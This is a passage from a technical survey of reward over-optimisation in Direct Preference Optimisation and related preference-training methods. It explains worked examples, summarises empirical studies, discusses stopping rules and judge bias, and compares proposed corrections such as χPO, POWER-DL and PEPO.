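Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between a₁ and a₃. The raters correctly favour a₁, with a reward gap of 1. The implicit reward gap between these two responses is βθ, so DPO settles close to θ = 1/β. With β = 1, the probabilities become 67% for a₁, 9% for a₂ and 24% for a₃. The best response, a₂, has lost most of its probability, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.85. This happens even though the labels as a whole matched the true preferences, and more labels in the same proportions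 would not help.

The outcome depends on which pairs the developers collected. If nearly all the comparisons were between a₁ and a₂ instead, DPO would settle near θ = −0.5, and the average reward would rise to 2.20. Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as a projection that finds the closest reward function the policy can express, with closeness weighted by how often each pair occurs in the dataset.

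Reward-model RL avoids this failure if its reward model is accurate. A separate reward model can represent information about quality that the policy can't, such as scores of 2, 3 and 1 for the three responses. The starting policy incurs no KL penalty, so a policy that maximises reward minus penalty must have an average reward at least as high as the starting policy's, a guarantee that DPO lacks.

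This failure goes further than the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues describe, because a response with a higher true reward loses probability while one with a lower true reward gains it. Poor coverage by the reference model can't explain the failure, since that model produces each response a third of the time. But the policy in this example has only one parameter, and the general analysis holds only when β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point. A real language model, with billions of parameters, is more flexible, and the example gives no estimate of how large its error would be.

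### Applying the Goodhart test

A direct method shows a Goodhart effect only if true quality falls while the training loss improves. The refusal experiment meets this test most clearly, because the DPO loss fell during training and so did the refusal rate, the only thing the training was meant to raise. Benign displacement doesn't meet the test, even though the preferred responses lose probability in the same way.

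The one-parameter policy also meets the test. With β = 1, its loss on comparisons of a₁ and a₃ falls from 0.69 to 0.58 while the average reward falls. The loss would fall just as much on fresh comparisons in the same proportions, so this isn't overfitting. A developer could find the error only by comparing a₂ more often or by measuring the quality of the policy's own responses.

Whether fitting an unlucky comparison produces a Goodhart effect depends on where the policy starts. In the second Type I version it does, because the average reward drops from 0.84 to 0.67 as the policy fits the label. Type II also shows a Goodhart effect. Both cases are also overfitting, because new labels on the rare pair would mostly contradict the old one. In the first Type I version the average reward rises from 0.33 to 0.42, so there is no Goodhart effect, although the policy ends well short of the best available.

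Unanimous labels push the model to favor the winner over the loser more strongly, which can raise or lower quality. If the winner is better, raising its probability from 80% to nearly 100% increases the average reward but reduces variety. Quality falls only if the winner was the worse response or if the probability taken from the loser goes to something even worse.

The loss doesn't fully determine the probability of unseen responses, but this freedom is not a Goodhart effect by itself either. In the three-response example, moving from the second policy to the third sharply lowers the average reward, but the loss stays at 0.69, so the measure hasn't improved. The freedom becomes part of a Goodhart effect when an update that lowers the loss also moves probability to a bad unseen response, as happened when training for No over Never produced Yes.

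## Measured over-optimisation in direct preference methods

The refusal experiment and the small three-response examples show that a direct method can make a model worse while its loss improves. They don't show how often or how soon this happens in ordinary preference training. To find out, researchers have to train many models, vary how hard they optimise, and judge each model's answers.

### The first systematic experiments

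Rafailov and colleagues published the first systematic study of over-optimisation in direct preference methods in June 2024. They trained openly released Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, the task on which DPO had beaten PPO a year earlier. After ordinary fine-tuning on the task, they trained each size on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using each of DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations.

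Each run lasted one epoch, a single pass through the data. At four points during the run and again at the end, the model summarised 256 posts it had not trained on. GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with one from the dataset, with the two presented in random order because judge models tend to favour a particular position. The model's win rate stands in for true quality.

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The same thing happened within single runs. When β was small, so that the policy could move far from the reference model, summary quality peaked after about a quarter of the epoch and then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. The position of the peak is approximate because each run had so few checkpoints.

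The model peaked only a quarter of the way through the epoch, after roughly 180 of about 720 updates, each on 128 pairs. The learning rate had just finished its 150-update warm-up. Training on another 69,000 comparisons then made the model worse. None of them was a repeat, so memorising repeated pairs can't be the cause.

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the two larger models did, and it began to over-optimise almost immediately. The larger models produced far better summaries, and the largest was less prone to decline. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models reduced over-optimisation, while the policy's size hardly changed where performance peaked. In a direct method, the same network is both policy and implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

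IPO over-optimised less than DPO, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. But IPO also ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β, so some of its runs may not have gone far enough for quality to decline. SLiC behaved much like DPO, even though its loss stops rewarding wider margins once they reach 1. So the unlimited reward DPO gives for wider margins when labels are unanimous can't fully explain over-optimisation. Unlike SLiC, IPO also penalises margins that grow too wide, which may be why it controlled the KL divergence better.

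Each win rate is based on only 256 posts, so a single dip would mean little. The evidence is that the pattern repeats across losses, model sizes and values of β. In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues report the same trend for a different model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues.

### How closely the decline follows the curve for reward-model RL

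Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to their results, using the win rate in place of the gold score. The formula is R(d) = d(a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as Gao's formula.

This makes the result less specific than it first appears, because a quadratic in d is the form that Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n sampling. The two curves are hard to tell apart near the peak. Scale both so that they start at zero and peak at d = 1 with a gain of 20 percentage points:

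| Distance d | Reinforcement-learning form, 20d(1 − log d) | Best-of-n form, 20d(2 − d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.9 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.5 | 17.8 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 0.0 |

Up to one and a half times the peak distance, the curves differ by at most about 3.3 points, well within the six-point margin of error of a single win rate. Choosing between them would require good measurements at about twice the peak distance. The fits therefore support a rise and fall against √KL, but they are weak evidence that DPO declines the way PPO does.

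Unlike a gold score, a win rate also can't exceed 100%, so a policy that keeps improving will gain fewer and fewer points as it approaches that limit. Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula on data well beyond the range they used to choose it, and showed how b shrinks as reward models grow. Rafailov and colleagues report neither result for direct methods, so a developer couldn't use their curve to predict where a new model will peak.

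### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have found the same rise and fall in newer models. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the Reddit summaries. They replaced the human labels with those of a "golden" reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and also used it to judge the trained policy's summaries. They trained for two epochs at β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, using three random seeds.

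At β = 0.01, DPO over-optimised. Its win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then fell as the KL divergence grew. Win rates also fell for most of the published corrections tested alongside it.

Nguyen and colleagues trace the decline to a weakness in the penalty that is built into direct losses. Let ρ be the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the winner minus that of the loser, so that the margin Δ is βρ. At the start of training ρ is zero, and close to that point the DPO loss is approximately

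log 2 − (β/2) · average of ρ + (β²/8) · average of ρ²

The middle term raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and the last term discourages large changes. Tang and colleagues had proved earlier that if the current policy generated the pairs, reducing the last term would move the policy in the same direction as reducing the KL divergence. But in offline training the pairs come from a fixed dataset, so this match holds only while the policy is close to the reference model. Once the policy has moved away, part of the last term lowers the probability of both responses in a pair and shifts that probability to other responses.

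In an example with four possible responses, the gradient of the last term pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the true KL divergence when β was large. As β became small, the agreement dropped quickly, and the gradients could even point in opposing directions. This would explain why quality falls mainly at small β and late in training, when the penalty is least like the KL penalty it replaces. The expansion is accurate only near the starting point, so it can't predict how large the fall in quality will be.

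In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) used DPO as a baseline for their own method. They used it to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion (Yi-34B) on the public UltraFeedback dataset, with β = 0.1. After every epoch, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with its answers from before DPO training. For all four models, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly.

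| Study | Models | Source of labels | Judge | Peak for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion | People | GPT-4 Turbo | About 25% of an epoch at small β |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Reward model | The same reward model | 30% to 40% of the data at β = 0.01 |
| Barla and colleagues | Four models, 7 to 34 billion | GPT-4 | Llama 3, 70 billion | After the first few epochs at β = 0.1 |

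The peak comes much later in the last study, by Barla and colleagues, but their training was also much gentler. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here equal to 0.5% to 1.5% of the model's parameters. They also trained on the same pairs several times, so ordinary overfitting may explain part of the drop, and they used a single random seed.

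Rafailov and colleagues sampled summaries from the policy's full distribution, which occasionally produces an unlikely word that spoils the rest of the text. Barla and colleagues had the model choose the most probable token at each step by default, and quality still fell, so the decline is not due only to unlucky sampling.

None of these studies repeats the full set of experiments at the scale of the largest commercial models. The biggest model has 34 billion parameters and was trained only through small adapters. The 2024 study is the broadest of the three, but its largest model has 6.9 billion parameters. Rafailov et al. and Nguyen et al. both cite limited computing power as the reason for not going further.

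*Olmo 3* (2025) adds some evidence from larger models. It describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with their whole training recipe. The reasoning versions went through ordinary fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. With DPO, performance on different tasks peaked at different amounts of preference data, and training on more data than that made it worse. The developers therefore tuned the size of the dataset, as they would the learning rate. This is the same rise and fall, measured against the amount of data instead of the KL divergence.

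The same report also shows why developers still use DPO. Each of the three stages improved the models, and reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after ordinary fine-tuning. Tülu 3, another open recipe, also has a DPO stage. Geng and colleagues report a clear gain from DPO for its 8-billion-parameter model, but their figures compare the model only before and after that stage, so they can't show whether it was better partway through.

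### Choosing when to stop

Stopping training at the peak of quality requires a measurement that shows when quality starts to fall, and the measurements that training produces automatically do this poorly. In the 2024 experiments, neither the loss nor ranking accuracy had any clear relationship with win rate among models of the same size. Developers who train networks to predict labels usually stop when the loss on held-out data is lowest, but that rule doesn't carry over to DPO.

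In runs by Barla and colleagues, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate, and higher held-out loss tended to go with better answers. Held-out loss depends only on responses that somebody else wrote, so it does not directly measure the quality of the model's own responses, which determine its win rate.

A mathematical model that Geng and colleagues use to explain learning from weak teachers shows how the loss can miss the peak. The student in their model is a simple classifier defined by a list of weights. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the correct ones:

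accuracy = 1 − angle/180°

The student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. With a simplified preference loss, the average update always points in the direction of the difference between the two teachers' weights, once both are scaled to the same length.

Suppose the student's weights start 53° away from the correct weights, and the direction of the updates is 60° away, with an error unrelated to the student's. The student's accuracy starts at about 70%. At first the updates add information missing from the student's weights, and accuracy climbs to 74%. With more training, the updates outweigh the student's initial weights, and accuracy falls towards 67%, the accuracy of a classifier whose weights point in the direction of the updates. The average preference loss improves at every step, even after accuracy peaks.

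Geng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the student improves if training runs for the right length of time, which they call a "sweet spot". Their theorem defines that length by how far the teachers and the student are from the correct weights, so a developer would need to know those weights to calculate it.

The alternative is to measure quality during training. Barla and colleagues did this after every epoch, so their claim that it is impossible is too strong. It does take time and money, because the model has to write hundreds of answers at each checkpoint and a judge has to compare them. It also brings back the kind of scorer that direct methods were meant to avoid, although the scorer is now used to choose between finished checkpoints instead of to guide each update.

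Choosing a checkpoint by a noisy score has its own regressional Goodhart effect. Suppose a developer has 35 checkpoints, five for each of seven values of β, and all of them are equally good. With 256 test prompts, each measured win rate has a standard error of about three points. If the errors were independent, the checkpoint with the highest score would appear six or seven points better than it really was. In practice every checkpoint answers the same prompts, so the errors partly cancel when checkpoints are compared. Testing the selected checkpoint on fresh prompts would give an unbiased estimate of its win rate, but if the checkpoints do differ in quality, the developer may still have picked the wrong one.

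*Olmo 3* raises the further difficulty that no single stopping point is best for every task if performance on different tasks peaks at different amounts of data. A developer who stops when performance on general conversation peaks may have gone past the peak for another skill, and the average win rate would not show this.

### Whether the judge or the model's size explains the decline

Most of this evidence relies on a language model's judgement of quality, which is itself a proxy. In the 2024 experiments, people had labelled the summaries and GPT-4 judged the results. If GPT-4's criteria differ from people's, a policy could score worse with GPT-4 while getting better at pleasing people. In the earlier example with padded answers, a judge that penalised padding would show the same fall in quality even if the raters had been right to value it.

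GPT-4's bias towards longer answers could also hide a decline. If the summaries grew longer during training, this bias favoured the later checkpoints, and the true decline was steeper than the measured one. Randomising the order of the summaries removes position bias but not length bias.

How much the choice of judge can matter is clear from another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which they trained on Anthropic's dialogues and compared the models' answers with the preferred ones in the dataset:

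| Training method | Win rate, reward model as judge | Win rate, GPT-4-family model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82% | 71% |
| DPO with a length correction | 84% | 58% |

The reward model slightly favours the corrected version, while the other judge favours ordinary DPO by 13 points. When judges disagree this much, which model appears to have over-optimised would depend on the choice of judge. It therefore matters that the rise and fall appeared under GPT-4 Turbo, a Llama model and a trained reward model, although all three learned from human text or human preferences and may share some biases. A panel of careful human readers comparing checkpoints from before and after the peak would provide better evidence than a fourth judge model.

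Another objection is that the models were small and the problem may disappear with scale. The largest model in the 2024 study did hold up best, but three sizes give little evidence of how far that trend continues, and Barla and colleagues still found a drop at 34 billion parameters. Larger models may also tolerate more training before they decline, which would move the peak without removing it. A developer who then trained for longer, or lowered β to get more from the data, could run into the decline again.

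### Damage to the model, or a misleading measure

The decline could also come from general damage to the model. Training changes a model's weights, and changing them far enough in almost any direction will make its writing worse. A model that repeats itself or becomes incoherent would lose comparisons regardless of the labels it was trained on. In that case, the fall in win rate would be little evidence about what the labels measured.

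This objection depends partly on definitions. If the text becomes garbled while the training loss keeps improving, it still counts as an extremal Goodhart effect. It is a plain training failure only if the loss also gets worse.

The 2024 results make it unlikely that a breakdown in training explains the bad checkpoints in general. If it did, those checkpoints should have had high losses, and loss should have predicted win rate, but it hardly did. However, a weak relationship across many checkpoints doesn't prove that the loss was improving in the particular runs where quality fell. Rafailov and colleagues also computed their losses on the held-out posts, whereas the Goodhart test requires the loss on the training pairs. Plotting that loss and the quality of the answers over the same steps of the same run would settle the point.

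### An experiment with a known reward

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as quality. They would choose a reward that can score any response, use it to label pairs of responses, train a policy on those pairs with a direct method, and score the policy's own answers with the same reward. Gao and colleagues did this for reward-model RL. Researchers would also need to record the loss, the KL divergence and the average reward at each checkpoint, for several values of β.

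They would then repeat the training with one thing changed at a time. Adding a bonus for length before labelling, but not when scoring, would imitate biased raters. Assigning the labels by coin toss would show how much harm comes from moving the weights when the labels carry no information at all. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Possible cause of the decline | Result that would point to it |
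|---|---|
| The judge's taste differs from the raters' | No decline when one reward both labels and judges |
| Raters make systematic errors | A decline appears only with the added bias, and more labels don't help |
| The data cover too few responses | A decline appears with correct labels and shrinks as coverage improves |
| Moving the weights damages the model | Coin-toss labels cause a similar decline at the same KL divergence |

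Nguyen and colleagues ran the first part of this experiment. Their golden reward model supplied the labels and scored the answers, so neither a difference in taste nor rater bias can explain why DPO declined at β = 0.01. The golden model predicted held-out human preferences only 75% of the time, so people might not have noticed the same decline. This doesn't weaken the test, because the model's scores define quality here.

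The most likely remaining causes are poor coverage and damage from changing the weights, and the published results don't distinguish between them. Nguyen and colleagues favour a version of the coverage explanation, in which the policy drifts away from the responses in the dataset. They didn't train on random labels or vary how much of the response space the data covered, and they report win rates and KL divergences but not the training loss. Their experiment shows that correct labels are not enough to prevent the decline, but strictly speaking it doesn't complete the Goodhart test.

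Correct labels don't always lead to a decline either. When Geng and colleagues rewarded bold headings, the measure was also known exactly, and DPO raised it far beyond anything in the training data. Summary quality is much harder to extrapolate. A preference for three headings over two suggests that more are better, but a few thousand comparisons of ordinary summaries provide little information about the strange ones a policy may write once it has moved far from the reference model.

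## What the proposed corrections fix and what they assume

Training on comparisons that cover too few responses can make a policy worse, either because the dataset lacks the information needed to do better or because the training method uses the available information badly. Huang and colleagues argue that DPO uses it badly. No method can learn the quality of a response from comparisons that contain no information about it, but training can keep the policy from giving that response much probability. Theorists who study reinforcement learning from fixed datasets call this pessimism, which means treating a poorly covered response as worse than its estimated value. Most proposed corrections to DPO are forms of pessimism that differ mainly in how they identify poor coverage.

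### What a coverage coefficient measures

Suppose the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is then

C = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The coefficient C is how many times likelier a response is under the policy than under the reference model, averaged over the responses the policy writes. The reference model has C = 1. A policy that always gives a response the reference model gives half the time has C = 2, and one that always gives a one-in-a-thousand response has C = 1,000. A high coefficient means poor coverage. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it is only 6.9 in the one-in-a-thousand case.

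The coefficient limits how much an error in the learned reward can mislead a policy. Let e(y) be the error for response y, and let s be its typical size (root mean square) on the reference model's responses. Then

E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |e|] ≤ √(E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]) · √(E_ref[e²]) = √C · s

The middle step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. With s = 0.05, the average error is at most 0.07 for a policy with C = 2. For a policy with C = 1,000, the bound is 1.6, which is too large to be useful if rewards run from 0 to 1.

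Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C among all the policies the model could represent. A single response that the data rarely cover can make such a guarantee useless, because some policy gives that response nearly every time, and DPO may end up close to that policy if it overestimates the response's reward. A stronger guarantee compares the trained policy with one good policy and depends only on that policy's C. If the data cover the good policy well, gaps elsewhere do not weaken the guarantee. Because the reference model has C = 1, this guarantee would also ensure that, with enough data, training cannot make the model much worse than it was at the start.

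### A safe response and an overrated one

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses and a dataset of n comparisons. With n = 10, the reference model gives a safe response 50% of the time, a useless one 40%, a good one 5%, and a bad one 5%. The developer has narrowed the reward function to two candidates, the true one and a version that swaps the scores of the good and bad responses.

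Ten comparisons contain twenty responses, so the chance that neither the good nor the bad response appears is 0.9^20, or about 12%. In that case both candidates fit the labels equally well, and the developer may pick the wrong one. With β = 0.1, the wrong estimate leads to these policies:

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
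| Good | 1 | 0 | 5% | <1% | <1% |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 40% | <1% | 2% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

The DPO column uses the usual formula. The safe response gets a weight of 0.5 · e^5, or about 74, the bad one gets 0.05 · e^10, or about 1,101, and the other two get 0.45 between them. Dividing by the total gives the safe response 6% and the bad one 94%. The last column shows χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation), the correction Huang and colleagues propose. χPO starts from the same wrong estimate but ends up better than the reference model.

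This caution has a price. If the developer had picked the right candidate, DPO would have averaged 0.97 and χPO only 0.62.

A larger β also protects DPO in this small example. With β = 0.5, DPO would average 0.33, nearly as much as χPO does with β = 0.1. But Huang and colleagues argue that a large β generally restricts the policy too much when the estimate is right, and they give a more elaborate example in which DPO does badly at every β.

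### How χPO limits the gain in probability

χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's objective, β times the χ² divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2. Training therefore pays directly for poor coverage. Write z for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The best policy under each objective then satisfies

DPO: r(y) = β · log z + constant

χPO: r(y) = β · (z + log z) + constant

The constant is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels as before, and χPO needs only a one-line change to the DPO loss, replacing log z with z + log z. The loss also clips very large margins. The KL penalty is still needed because, with the χ² penalty alone, a probability can reach exactly zero, where the rearrangement is no longer valid.

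The cap on z follows in a few steps. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. Both distributions add up to one, so at least one response has z ≤ 1, and for that response z + log z is at most 1. No other response can exceed its reward by more than R, so z + log z is at most 1 + R/β everywhere. Where z is above 1 its logarithm is positive, and hence

χPO: z ≤ 1 + R/β

The same argument with log z alone gives

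DPO: z ≤ exp(R/β)

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, χPO's cap is 11 and DPO's is about 22,000. In the four-response example, χPO makes the bad response 5.2 times as likely, raising it from 5% to 26%. The two methods differ more on rarer responses. If the reference model gives some response once in 100,000 times, and the estimate wrongly scores it 1 and everything else 0, DPO would give that response 18% of the time and χPO at most about 0.01%.

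The cap limits only how much probability a response can gain. Under both methods, a response that scores badly can still lose probability by a factor of around exp(R/β), so χPO gives little protection to a good response whose estimated score is too low.

The resulting guarantee has the stronger form. Leaving out constants, χPO falls short of any comparison policy by at most about

√(C/n) + β · C + 1/(β · n)

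where C belongs to the comparison policy. The second term is the cost of too much caution and the third the cost of too little. The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from the data. The constants also include a factor of e^(2R), about 7 for R = 1 but 22,000 for R = 5, so the formula describes how the shortfall shrinks and is little help in deciding how many comparisons to collect. The theorem further assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy. The one-parameter policy that Gopalan and colleagues used to show DPO failing with unlimited honest labels would not meet this condition.

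### χPO on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds. These are the win rates at the end of each run:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
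| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings, in the first row, the two methods perform equally well within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that a poor choice of β or too many epochs does much less damage. With β = 0.005, DPO's summaries almost never win after four epochs, whereas χPO's still win about half the time. But χPO's win rate still fell by eight points between two and four epochs at β = 0.05. When both methods use the same β, χPO also stays closer to the reference model, so part of the difference in results comes from comparing a more conservative setting with a less conservative one.

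χPO has some independent support from rival researchers. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with β = 0.01, χPO was the only earlier correction whose win rate did not fall.

### Adding a supervised loss

A simpler correction adds an ordinary fine-tuning term to the DPO loss. The term rewards the policy for keeping typical responses likely, usually the preferred ones in the dataset. This works against the tendency of both responses in a pair to lose probability together. Earlier proofs of the stronger guarantee for this combination assume that the set of available policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two available policies is also available.

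Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails without convexity, and the four-response example shows why. Suppose training can choose only between DPO's optimal policies for the two candidate rewards. These policies agree on the probabilities of the safe and useless responses but swap those of the good and bad responses. The dataset contains neither the good nor the bad response, so both policies have the same DPO loss. The added term, averaged over the reference model's responses, is also the same because the reference model gives the good and bad responses equal probability. Training can therefore select the policy that gives the bad response 94% of the time.

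A half-and-half mixture of the two policies would do better on the added term, since the logarithm heavily penalises giving a response almost no probability. The mixture's average true reward would be 0.50, the same as always giving the safe response. If the set of policies were convex, training could find that mixture. But language models don't satisfy this condition, because generally no single neural network can reproduce the average of the output probabilities of two networks of the same design.

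### Weighting pairs by importance

Nguyen and colleagues start from their finding that the penalty inside a direct loss resembles a true KL penalty only while the policy is close to its starting point. Fresh responses from the policy would fix this, but generating and labelling them is expensive. They approximate the effect by multiplying each pair's loss by an importance weight,

w = [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] · [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

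with a ceiling to stop a few pairs from dominating. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more. If both responses have become a tenth as likely as they were, the pair's weight drops to 0.01 and it hardly affects training any more.

The reweighted average equals the average over the policy's own responses only if the dataset's source can produce everything that the policy might write. When the policy starts to write responses outside that range, the dataset has no labels for them, and reweighting can't supply any. Nguyen and colleagues call the resulting bias "a blessing in disguise", because the weights of the existing pairs shrink and training slows to a halt. At β = 0.01, their policy stopped at a √KL of about 5.5 without anyone choosing a stopping point, and its summaries didn't get worse. The weights don't undo a shift to bad responses that has already happened.

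They also compared several corrections at ordinary settings, with β = 0.05 and one epoch. The first two rows are win rates against the preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogues. The last two are standard benchmarks, for models trained on UltraFeedback:

| | DPO | DPO with supervised loss | χPO | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues, reward model as judge | 81.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 84.6% |
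| Dialogues, GPT-4 as judge | 71.1% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | 5.8% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.39 | 5.29 | 5.09 | 5.44 |

Importance weighting, the researchers' own method, leads in three of the four rows, but by a few points at most. χPO comes first on one benchmark and last on another. A correction against over-optimisation may therefore bring little benefit, or even hurt performance, at settings where DPO has not declined far.

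### When somebody else wrote the responses

χPO uses the reference model to measure coverage, which makes sense only if the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. In the two examples that Rashidinejad and Tian used against DPO, the responses come from elsewhere, and χPO fails too. It does so for any β up to 1/3 when a poor response wins by chance, and for any β up to 1 when a good one loses by chance.

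Coverage coefficients explain the first failure. In one version of the example, the reference model gives the poor response a third of the time, so a policy that always gave it would have C = 3 by χPO's measure, which suggests good coverage. But the poor response appears, on average, only once among the 2N responses in N comparisons. C calculated from the dataset would be 2N, or 2,000 for a thousand comparisons. χPO's penalty is far too small because it is calculated from the reference model instead of the dataset.

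The two papers don't contradict each other, as Rashidinejad and Tian acknowledge, because the guarantee of Huang and colleagues assumes that the reference model generated the data. They object that this assumption is restrictive, since developers often reuse comparisons of other models' responses. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a pool of models including GPT-4. χPO's own test probably also used other models' responses, since the Reddit comparisons date from 2020 and the Pythia models from 2023. χPO still resisted decline in that test, so it may still help when the assumption fails, even though the guarantee no longer applies.

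Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, has a separate remedy for each type of failure. The first part, POWER, changes the objective. It maximises a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the labels support, plus a weighted entropy, which measures variety but counts some responses more than others. Its guarantee compares the trained policy with the best policy that the dataset covers, whoever wrote the responses. The trained policy can therefore move far from the reference model where the dataset has plenty of comparisons.

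The second part, dynamic labels, changes the labels during training. A comparison's effect on the policy is proportional to the gap between its label and the policy's current prediction. If the label is 1 and the predicted probability is 0.5, the gap is 0.5, and moving the label to 0.55 cuts the gap to 0.05. POWER-DL adjusts labels to shrink this gap for comparisons it treats as untrustworthy, which protects a good response that lost one comparison by chance. A rare but correct comparison could lose its influence in the same way.

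POWER-DL scored up to 13.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 higher on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge. These gains are much larger than those in the table above, but they are the best results from several set-ups. Rashidinejad and Tian tried the method on existing datasets and on responses sampled from the initial model. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, sometimes dropped sharply after DPO but held steady or improved with POWER-DL. A higher final score doesn't establish that quality no longer peaks and then falls during training.

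### Requiring several models to agree

Barla and colleagues use disagreement between models as a sign of poor coverage, so they don't need to know who wrote the responses. Their method, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), divides the dataset into separate parts and trains a small adapter on each with a slightly altered DPO loss. To answer a prompt, it gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any of these models assigns to it.

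Suppose one model gives three responses 50%, 48% and 2% of the time, and another gives them 50%, 2% and 48%. Each has overrated a different response. The lowest values are 50%, 2% and 2%, and after rescaling the first response gets 93%. (This leaves out a correction that puts the models on a common scale.)

PEPO's guarantee has the stronger form and doesn't require knowing where the responses came from, but it holds only in the tabular case, where the policy has a separate adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model. The theorem also requires a large ensemble, for example 43 models for 100 prompts, ten responses to each and 95% confidence. Barla and colleagues used two or three in their main experiments, because dividing the data further left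 each model with too little. They also took the minimum one token at a time, which is faster but only approximates the procedure in the theorem.

Judged by win rate against the starting model, PEPO improved and then levelled off over the epochs in which DPO peaked and fell. At each method's best epoch, the results on UltraFeedback were

| | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
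| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Barla and colleagues attribute the gap to UltraFeedback's mixed sources, since the other two methods' guarantees don't hold for such data. In a synthetic experiment, the gap narrowed when the reference model supplied the responses. PEPO produces a set of models and a rule for combining them, so it generates text more slowly than DPO, and developers can't use the result as the starting point for another stage of training.

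By their account, no direct method yet has the stronger guarantee for general policies when the source of the data is unknown. χPO has it for general policies when the source is known, and PEPO has it for tabular policies when the source is unknown.

### Good coverage of the wrong reward

All of these guarantees assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. If the raters share a bias, their labels follow the same model with a different reward, the true one plus the bias. The guarantees still hold, but they now apply to the policy's performance on the biased reward.

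The hurried raters favoured a long answer about 60% of the time, although their true judgement would have favoured the short one. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, coverage is excellent, and a pessimistic method has no poorly covered answer to penalise. With β = 0.1, DPO gives the long answer 98% of the time and χPO 91%. An ensemble would do no better, because every part of the dataset contains the same bias and the models' predictions would all agree.

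Pessimism can help against bias by accident when raters overrate a rare feature. In the earlier example with wrong, good and padded answers, the reference model wrote the padded answer 1% of the time, and DPO with β = 0.05 raised that to 75%. χPO with the same β would raise it to only 6%, because the cap applies to any rare response with a high score, whatever the reason for the score. But reducing β to 0.005 would raise it to 47%, so χPO delays the decline without preventing it.

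Raters may also have preferences that no single reward can explain, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can then achieve the stronger guarantee, even when the raters' preferences are known to be one of two possibilities. They offer a version of χPO for this case, but it needs better data coverage.

### Correcting for random slips

Other methods model the errors in the labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) deals with random flips, which turn a correct label into a wrong one with some fixed probability ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

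L_robust = [(1 − ε) · L(y_w, y_l) − ε · L(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L(a, b) is the DPO loss with a as the winner. To check it, write L₊ for the loss with the correct label and L₋ for the loss with the wrong one. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε, so the average of the numerator is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋] + ε[(1 − ε)L₋ − εL₊] = (1 − 2ε)L₊

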